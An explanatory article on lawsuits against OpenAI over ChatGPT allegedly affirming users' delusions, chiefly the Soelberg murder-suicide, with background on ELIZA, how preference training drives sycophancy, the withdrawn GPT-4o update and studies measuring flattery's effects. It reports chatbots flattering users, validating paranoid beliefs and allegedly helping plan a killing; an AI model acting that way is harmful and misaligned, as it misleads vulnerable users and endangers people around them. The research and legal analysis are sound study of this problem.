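# Liability for chatbots that affirm users' false or harmful beliefs

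## What a harmful affirmation is and how the law can respond

Chatbots are computer programs that answer people in conversational language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. People use it for homework and office work, and also to talk through quarrels, fears and plans. Some of what they tell it is false or dangerous, and its replies sometimes affirm it. If someone is then harmed, a court may have to decide whether the company is liable. American courts have begun to consider that question, largely under rules that are decades older than chatbots.

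In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. By his estate's account, Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours talking with ChatGPT in the preceding months. He had also posted several hours of video of the exchanges on YouTube. In the videos, ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose, according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*. Soelberg believed that his mother was monitoring him, and the replies affirmed this belief. When a blinking printer in her home office disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly answered that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, according to Courthouse News' *Bank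 sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The published chats contain no discussion of killing her or himself, but they are incomplete, and Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history.

The estates of Adams and of Soelberg, the son who killed her, have both sued OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, on 11 December 2025. It seeks to hold OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its business partner Microsoft and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors liable for her death. Collins and colleagues called it the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman over his death in the federal court in San Francisco on 29 December, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI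 federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The bank dates the deaths to 3 August, while Lyons dates them to 5 August. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and promised to review the filings, but its statement did not address the merits.

### Agreement and its neighbours

A harmful affirmation occurs when a chatbot agrees with or encourages a false belief or dangerous intention that the user brought to the conversation, and harm follows. The harm may fall on the user or on someone else, such as Adams, who the bank alleges never used ChatGPT. The related technical concept is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

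The definition covers both beliefs and intentions, and the difference matters in the Soelberg case. The public chats support the claim that ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was an enemy. Lyons also claims that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill her, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Unless the unpublished conversations support this second claim, Lyons's lawyers will have to argue that affirming the belief was enough for liability.

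Small changes to the facts would produce a different kind of complaint. If Soelberg had suspected no one and asked idly about a blinking light, and ChatGPT had replied that his mother was spying on him, the falsehood would have originated with the chatbot. If ChatGPT had explained how to commit a crime, the complaint would concern instructions, which are distinct from affirmation because a chatbot can provide either without the other. If he had shown signs of a crisis while asking about something else, and neither ChatGPT nor anyone at OpenAI had reacted, the complaint would concern a failure to intervene.

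A user does not have to be mentally ill for an affirmation to be harmful. In a hypothetical case, a tenant in good mental health is convinced that she can win a large sum from her landlord, although the deadline for suing passed years ago. She tells a chatbot this, and it replies that her claim is strong. She turns down a fair settlement offer, sues and loses her savings in legal costs. The chatbot's reply is a harmful affirmation because it agreed with a false belief she already held.

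Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often couched in spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care because of it until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. On his account, the error began with ChatGPT. Where an error began affects how a company can defend itself. A company can argue that the tenant already believed in her claim and would have sued anyway, but that argument is much weaker against a man who says he got the idea from the chatbot.

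The plaintiff in a Florida suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, which would be affirmation. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence addresses a failure to intervene, and does little to answer the allegation that ChatGPT's replies encouraged him.

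Real conversations often mix these kinds of conduct. A suit from November 2026, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him. The alleged conduct began as affirmation and later became instruction. The Soelberg case is also mixed. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking and built it into a universe. The initial ideas were his, but ChatGPT may have added some of its own, and only the full record of the conversations could show who introduced which idea.

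### Three legal routes

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. If that person has died, the estate and close relatives can bring two kinds of claim. A wrongful death claim covers what the survivors have lost, while a survival action continues the claim the dead person could have brought. The two Soelberg suits each include both kinds. A tort case involves no prosecutor and sends nobody to prison. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not.

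Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law required. It has four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person reasonable care. OpenAI's duty to Soelberg, a user, is an easier argument than its duty to his mother, a stranger to the product.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that care. The bank alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week so that GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, would reach the market a day before a Google release. It also alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises.
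- **Causation.** The breach led to the injury. Lyons alleges that the deaths would not have happened "but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Two deaths leave little to dispute here.

Strict product liability makes the maker of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. The plaintiff has to show a defect, causation and damage, but not that the maker was careless. A jury could decide that OpenAI's engineers took every reasonable precaution and still hold the company liable if ChatGPT counts as a product and a defect in it caused the death. Plaintiffs in these cases mostly allege a design defect, which is a fault in the design of a whole product line rather than in one unit.

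One test for a defect is whether a product performs as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life, argue in their case against OpenAI that ChatGPT failed this test. Lyons similarly argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate a user's delusions and so put the user's family at risk.

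Both Soelberg suits also allege a failure to warn. For this claim, strict liability differs less from negligence, because even under strict liability the plaintiffs must argue about what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the risk.

The usual remedy in tort is damages, money that compensates for the loss. Both estates also want punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish especially bad conduct. Some plaintiffs care at least as much about an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The bank wants one that would require OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT.

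A court can also grant an injunction early in a case. In April 2026 a woman suing under the name Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her while he stalked her. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her demands, which include safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs and an end to therapy through ChatGPT. Four days after she filed, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This was an emergency measure to keep the situation from changing, issued long before a court could decide whether OpenAI was liable.

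Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat their customers. US state attorneys general bring many of these cases. They must show that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, but they usually don't have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. If they win, a court can impose civil penalties, order refunds and forbid the practice. A company would be an obvious target if it advertised its chatbot as safe for people in distress while its own tests showed the chatbot endorsing their delusions.

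Many states took this route against OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Eight attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states filed separately but that their suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Texas sued the same month under its consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that the chatbot often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

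Private plaintiffs can also use some of these laws. Both Soelberg suits include a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can get an injunction and the return of lost money under that statute, but not compensation for a death, so the estates' claims under it supplement their tort claims.

A legislature or an agency can also regulate in advance, by setting a rule before anyone is hurt. A regulator can then enforce the rule by showing that the company broke it, even if no one was injured. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides, uses the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which develops safety standards for consumer products, some of them mandatory, and coordinates recalls. Other regulators can impose fines or order a change in the product. The advantage of this approach is that regulators can act before anyone dies,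 but whoever writes the rule has to foresee the danger well enough to describe it. "Do not agree with false beliefs" is a hard rule to write for a program that people also use for fiction, prayer and argument.

Plaintiffs can rely on an existing statute in a private lawsuit. In May 2026 a family sued OpenAI over drug advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave before an overdose, so their complaint is about instructions. Watwe reports in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that the family relied on the usual tort claims and on a California provision that prohibits AI from making its medical advice appear to come from a licensed professional.

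### What an early ruling decides

News reports about these cases often concern a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and readers easily mistake the ruling for a verdict. A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and makes legal claims based on them. The defendant can respond by asking the judge to end the case early because the allegations, even if true, would not establish liability. This request is called a motion to dismiss, or a demurrer in California state courts. For the purpose of the ruling, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim.

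If the answer is no, the claim fails, though judges often let the plaintiff rewrite the complaint. OpenAI won outright this way against its rival xAI in a trade secret dispute. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains that xAI had already revised its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

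If the answer is yes, the case goes on, but the judge has not found that a chatbot produced the replies in the complaint, that its design was defective or that it caused anyone's death. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The bank could use discovery to press for the rest of Soelberg's chats. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reported that suits alleging that social media companies designed their platforms to addict young people got past a judge at a late stage in November 2025, but that ruling only sent the question to juries. After a trial, the losing side can appeal. The parties can also settle at any point, and a settlement normally leaves the question of fault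 open.

The best-known ruling in the Soelberg litigation was narrower than a ruling on an ordinary motion to dismiss. OpenAI had asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because the bank's case was already under way in state court. OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. It also complained of forum shopping and of an attempt to recover twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

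On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. The warning claims might also have different outcomes, since OpenAI could have known of a danger to users without knowing of a danger to the people around them. His order let the federal case proceed without deciding whether Lyons's allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable.

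Lyons's lawyers list the outcome as "Motion to Dismiss Denied" on their case page, Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*. The label is accurate, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that her legal theory survived a test. The case was still active in November 2026, by then before Judge William Orrick. Meanwhile, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) had coordinated the bank's suit with eleven others. That order, dated 3 February, paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge could take over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

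## Early chatbots and the trust people placed in them

The failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI depend partly on what the company knew, or should have known, about how people respond to chatbots. Some of the relevant evidence goes back to ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it between 1964 and 1966. A person typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the program typed a reply. Its best-known set of rules, the DOCTOR script, imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's method of encouraging patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them.

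### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA matched patterns of words and had almost no information about the world. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without knowing what "unhappy" means.

A script consisted of keywords, each with its own rules for building replies. Some keywords had a rank, and when a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA started with the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, "everybody" outranked "I". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind, so he wrote a rule that produced a reply asking who it was.

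The script printed with Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* is complete enough to trace a reply by hand. One line in its sample conversation is "My mother takes care of me." ELIZA handled it in three steps:

1. It scanned the sentence from left to right, looked up each word and swapped the first and second person, which gave "your mother takes care of you". "My" was the only word with reply rules attached, so it became the keyword. The script also labelled "mother" as a family word.
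2. It tried to decompose the sentence with the first pattern listed under "my", which looks for "your" followed somewhere by a family word. The pattern fitted, and ELIZA split off everything after "mother", leaving "takes care of you".
3. It reassembled a reply. The pattern had four replies, which ELIZA used in rotation. It had used the first, "Tell me more about your family", shortly before. The second consisted of "Who else in your family" plus the leftover fragment, so ELIZA typed "Who else in your family takes care of you".

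ELIZA could also save a reworded copy of a user's sentence containing "my" and use it when a later message contained no keyword. Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question linking this to "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

These rules did not depend on whether a statement was true. The same three steps could have turned "My mother is spying on me" into "Who else in your family is spying on you". Later, ELIZA might have mentioned "the fact that" she was spying. Both replies take the suspicion for granted. "I think I am being followed" would have triggered a different rule, whose first reply was "Do you really think so". The user's wording therefore determined whether ELIZA seemed to accept a belief or doubt it.

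ELIZA mostly returned the user's statement as a question or an echo. If Soelberg had typed that his printer was watching him, its DOCTOR script could have repeated the sentence or asked why he said so, but it had no information about printers to support the idea. A modern language model can agree outright and add reasons the user had not thought of. ChatGPT's alleged reply about Soelberg's printer asserted something beyond what he had typed.

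### What Weizenbaum saw

Weizenbaum's most famous observation is about his secretary. In the first published version, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), she had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. She knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, explained users' trust in the program without assuming they were foolish. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. They supplied the knowledge and insight that the program lacked, and so continued to feel understood. Attributing human qualities to a machine is called anthropomorphism. When it leads users to place confidence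 in the program, that confidence is called projected trust.

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of "judgment deserving of credibility", and added that "a certain danger lurks there". He was far more alarmed in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he concluded that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). He also used the secretary's story there as a warning, although in 1967 he had told it to show how well the illusion worked.

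Later writers named the phenomenon the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described it as people's readiness to read far more understanding into computer-produced words than is warranted. They also quote the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who wrote that small amounts of interactivity lead us to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object".

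The early evidence that people trusted chatbots is thin. The secretary asked for privacy, but she may simply not have wanted her boss to read over her shoulder. Weizenbaum reported that first-time users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a personal problem and pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of their apparent involvement was role-play. Berry and Ciston found that the wording of the sample conversation changed between an archived printout of March 1965 and its publication, and they think Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations. They had also wondered whether the secretary existed, but in August 2024 they announced that they were fairly certain of her name.

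Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines. An outline in Weizenbaum's archive describes experiments on people who believe they are understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. These experiments could have produced better evidence about users' trust, but he never ran them. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person conversation, but users' trust in it was not their main subject.

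The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with that group in 1967 and 1968, had run a relevant experiment without a computer in the late 1950s. He invited people to discuss a serious personal problem with a counsellor through a microphone, using only yes-or-no questions. The answers were random, but participants found advice in them, and when an answer seemed odd they looked for a meaning that would make it fit. The experiment shows how much sense people will make of random replies, though it doesn't measure trust in machines, because participants believed the counsellor was a person. Garfinkel regarded their behaviour as ordinary conversational competence. That account is more useful to a plaintiff than delusion, because a company can more easily foresee a normal response than a rare one.

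### Colby's hopes for computer therapy

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford University psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier programming work, saw the same technology as a treatment. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues proposed a conversational program for psychotherapy. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* (2024) quotes their forecast that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. The human therapist would help design and run the system and become "a much more efficient man". The three said that the program needed more work before clinical use and that the method had to prove beneficial first.

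Weizenbaum first objected to Colby's goal of automated psychotherapy on technical grounds. He wrote in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field, but that unsolved programming problems would delay the goal for a very long time. By 1976 his objection was moral. He believed that therapists help patients partly by coming to understand their troubles, and he was appalled that a practising psychiatrist would replace this with pure technique. His book that year argued more generally that people should never leave important decisions to computers, however capable, because computers lack compassion and wisdom.

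Colby and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether a patient needs to be understood or only needs to talk productively. Colby had the stronger practical point, since a patient with no therapist gets no human understanding either. But his plan would have worked only if patients were willing to confide in a program, and Weizenbaum's fear also rested on the expectation that they would be. Other psychiatrists evidently expected this too. According to Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum recalled many in the Boston area as "instant converts" who urged him to develop ELIZA for their profession, while the staff at Massachusetts General were cautious.

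### Experiments on social responses to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford ran controlled tests of whether people apply social rules to ordinary computers. In one series of experiments by Nass and his colleagues, a computer tutored participants and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants who rated the tutoring on that same computer gave kinder ratings than those who used a different computer or a paper questionnaire, much as people might soften criticism to a teacher's face. These participants also denied that anyone would be polite to a machine.

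In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B.J. Fogg and Nass tested how people respond to flattery from a computer. Participants played a guessing game with one. The researchers told one group that the computer's praise reflected their performance and another group that the praise was unrelated to it. A third group received neutral feedback. Participants who were praised felt better about themselves and the computer than those who received neutral feedback, and the effect was about as strong when they knew the praise was meaningless.

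Reeves and Nass thought that social cues triggered social habits automatically, even when people knew the computer was not a person. Weizenbaum, by contrast, thought that users attributed understanding to the program. The difference matters for the law because a notice can correct a mistaken belief much more easily than it can suppress a habit.

These effects may fade as a technology becomes familiar. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers, found no effect, and suggested that people respond socially mainly to newer technologies. If so, users might become less susceptible to chatbots over time. But chatbots, unlike desktop computers, are getting steadily better at conversation as people get used to them, so the effects may persist.

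In 2025 Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries held open-ended conversations with chatbots that varied in how human they seemed. More humanlike designs led people to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot, but did not consistently increase engagement or trust. Some design choices raised reported trust in Brazil but lowered it in Japan. So a lawyer who argues that a humanlike voice or manner caused a user's trust will need evidence about that feature and that kind of user.

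In nine studies published in 2025, Rubin and colleagues showed people supportive messages written by AI, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People found the same kind of message more empathic when they thought a human had written it. This is the best evidence here for the defence that disclosure changes how users respond. But the studies measured how supportive the messages felt, and a user may feel less comforted by an AI and still believe what it tells him.

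### From the history to foreseeability

Foreseeability in tort concerns whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the general kind of harm that occurred. Plaintiffs can build an argument on the history in four steps:

1. People trust conversational programs even when they know that they are talking to a machine.
2. Designers of such programs have known this since the 1960s.
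3. A company can therefore foresee that some users will rely on a chatbot when it agrees with them.
4. A notice that says "this is an AI" may not be enough to prevent the harm.

How well the evidence supports the claim about trust depends on what trust means. The secretary apparently confided in a program, and the Stanford participants were polite to computers and enjoyed their flattery, but none of them had to decide whether to rely on what a computer told them for anything important. The early record shows attachment but contains no case of someone harmed by acting on a reply. DOCTOR was unlikely to produce such a case, since it rarely asserted anything a user could act on.

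The difference between ELIZA and its successors also helps plaintiffs. ELIZA's replies deteriorated quickly once a user stopped playing the patient, which limited the illusion that it understood. Weizenbaum expected users to abandon their generous assumptions about the program when the excuses they had to make for it became too strained. A fluent modern chatbot gives users far fewer reasons to abandon them. If people attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a developer has little reason to expect more scepticism towards a chatbot that can discuss almost anything.

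It is easier to establish what designers knew in general than what they knew in detail. Weizenbaum published his warning in a leading computing journal, and his program spread widely. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how a copy by the programmer Bernie Cosell spread through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and how a magazine printed a short version for home computers in 1977 that led to hundreds of imitations. But people who knew of the program did not necessarily learn its lessons. For about fifty years, the AI community wrongly believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in the programming language Lisp, because Cosell's copy was in Lisp.

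Courts commonly hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, and an expert on chatbots would know about the ELIZA effect, so a plaintiff does not have to show that OpenAI's engineers had read Weizenbaum. It is harder to show that this knowledge covered the relevant danger. Weizenbaum used the phrase "delusional thinking" to describe the belief that a program understood its user, though lawyers in cases like Soelberg's will be tempted to cite it. He did not report that ELIZA had strengthened anyone's delusions of persecution.

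The history of ELIZA is hardly needed to show that everyday reliance on chatbots is foreseeable. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her claim is strong is using it for one of its obvious purposes, and any company that offers answers can foresee that people will believe some of them. The history matters more if a company argues that no sensible adult would take a program's word about a conspiracy. People who knew exactly what ELIZA was still treated it as a confidant, which weakens that argument. The history helps the estate of Suzanne Adams less, because the estate must also address the danger to someone who never used the product, a distinction that Judge Seeborg also drew.

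There is a fairly strong case against relying on a notice that a chatbot is an AI. Several states now require operators to disclose this, which protects people who would otherwise be deceived. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary knew it was a program, so a notice would have told her nothing new. A user can know that ChatGPT is software and still believe what it says about a printer, perhaps more readily if he thinks software has no reason to lie. A more useful notice would explain that the program tends to agree with its users. Even that might fail, because participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment enjoyed praise they knew was meaningless. But the experiment measured feelings in a brief game, so a company could still show that a specific, well-timed warning changes what people do. Whether a warning is legally adequate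 depends on the rules of product liability.

By 1967, Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA should reveal its misunderstandings instead of concealing them, and he had built a new version that could do so in a narrow field. When a user asked for the area of a ball, the program stated its assumption that a ball was a circle and asked whether to go on. The user typed "no", and it tried a sphere. He also hoped that a later version would build a model of what its user believed and detect contradictions in it. He predicted that conversations with such a program "would often turn into arguments".

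## Why language models agree with their users

Conversations with modern chatbots seldom turn into the arguments that Weizenbaum predicted, and much of the reason lies in how companies build them.

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply piece by piece, estimating which words are likely to come next. Developers usually train the model in three stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. During supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers the developer wrote or selected. Preference training then makes it more likely to produce the kinds of replies people like. Researchers have mostly blamed this last stage for sycophancy.

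### How preference training rewards agreement

In the classic form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which can score any reply. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards strange text that happens to score well.

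If this process worked perfectly, it would have an exact result, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyse the problem:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

- **Original probability** is the chance that the model would have given this reply to this message before preference training.
- **Reward** is the reply's score from the reward model.
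- **exp** is the exponential function: the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.
- **β** is the strength of the penalty. The smaller it is, the more a difference in reward matters. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of this quantity.)
- **∝** means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the results have to be rescaled so that they add up to 100%.

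Suppose a user writes that his mother is spying on him, and the model has only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that expresses doubt. The agreeing reply starts with a probability of 30%, its reward is 0.5 higher than the doubtful reply's, and β is 0.25. Since exp(0.5/0.25) is about 7.39, the agreeing reply has a weight of 0.30 × 7.39, or about 2.22, and the doubtful reply has a weight of 0.70. The agreeing reply's new probability is 2.22 divided by 2.92, or about 76%.

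A modest preference for agreeable replies among raters is enough to produce that result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for turning people's choices into scores, a reward gap of 0.5 means they preferred the agreeable reply about 62% of the time. With β doubled to 0.5, the share of agreeable replies would have risen only to 54%. With the original β but a starting share of 1%, it would have reached only 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost vanishes when the original model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks.

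They also prove that preference training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeable replies score higher than corrections on an average that gives extra weight to very high scores. A few very well-written flattering replies can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if corrections usually score better.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence for this explanation. According to the summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), they found that the commercial assistants of the time were sycophantic, and that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply. Those assistants are now obsolete, and Yang and colleagues dispute the conclusion that many researchers drew from the findings.

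Researchers tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after every stage of training. On a test of social sycophancy, for instance, OLMo 3 scored 53% after pre-training, 84% after fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. Across the three models and three tests, the fine-tuned copies were on average about as sycophantic as the finished models. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

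Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five families. Versions that had only been pre-trained rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every version from the later stages did. But Yang and colleagues found that pre-trained models often abandoned correct answers. Such models are hard to test because they can barely hold a conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to discard outputs in which a model invented its own questions. Both teams still found that the behaviour appeared well before training was complete.

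Preference training can clearly amplify sycophancy, but a developer who corrected only that stage would probably still have a sycophantic model. This weakens the defence, which a company might raise, that sycophancy reflects its customers' tastes and entered the model through their ratings, because the developer chose the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI's training data are not public, though, so results from small open models can only suggest what a plaintiff might find in them.

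### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

OpenAI has described one case in which user feedback did play a part. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

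OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

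OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem, since people who enjoy agreement will also give good marks to a model that agrees too much.

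By Sunday 27 April the fault was obvious. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The faulty update was in use for only a few days before OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version of GPT-4o, so lawyers for the Soelberg estates cannot blame it for months of conversations. They can, however, use OpenAI's account of the update as evidence of what the company knew. On 2 May 2025, three months before the deaths, OpenAI wrote that this kind of behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it did not mention danger to people around the user.

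OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they preferred its "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would withdraw the model again, as only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but kept it available through its API (OpenAI, 2026), so other deployers could keep building chatbots with it.

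### How often models affirm users, and the effect on judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of how models respond to people's conduct, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 messages and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

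Cheng and colleagues took one set of messages from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another set described harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side, and Reddit voters can misjudge who is in the wrong. Still, a chatbot that sides with half the people the forum judged to be in the wrong is a poor source of a second opinion.

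Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers set the chatbot to be either about as sycophantic as commercial products or not sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

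In one of those, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Neither the label nor a warm, humanlike style made a significant difference to how far the reply swayed them. This experiment is more direct evidence on disclosure than Rubin and colleagues' studies of empathy, because it measured people's judgement of their own conduct.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. The difference is modest, but under the training formula, a modest preference can have a large effect on a model.

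Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied a wider range of decisions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some consulted a chatbot before deciding and others decided alone.

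The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, not further apart as they would have if it had entrenched their views. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that people would end up further apart. When they instructed a chatbot to be even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart compared with people who had no chatbot.

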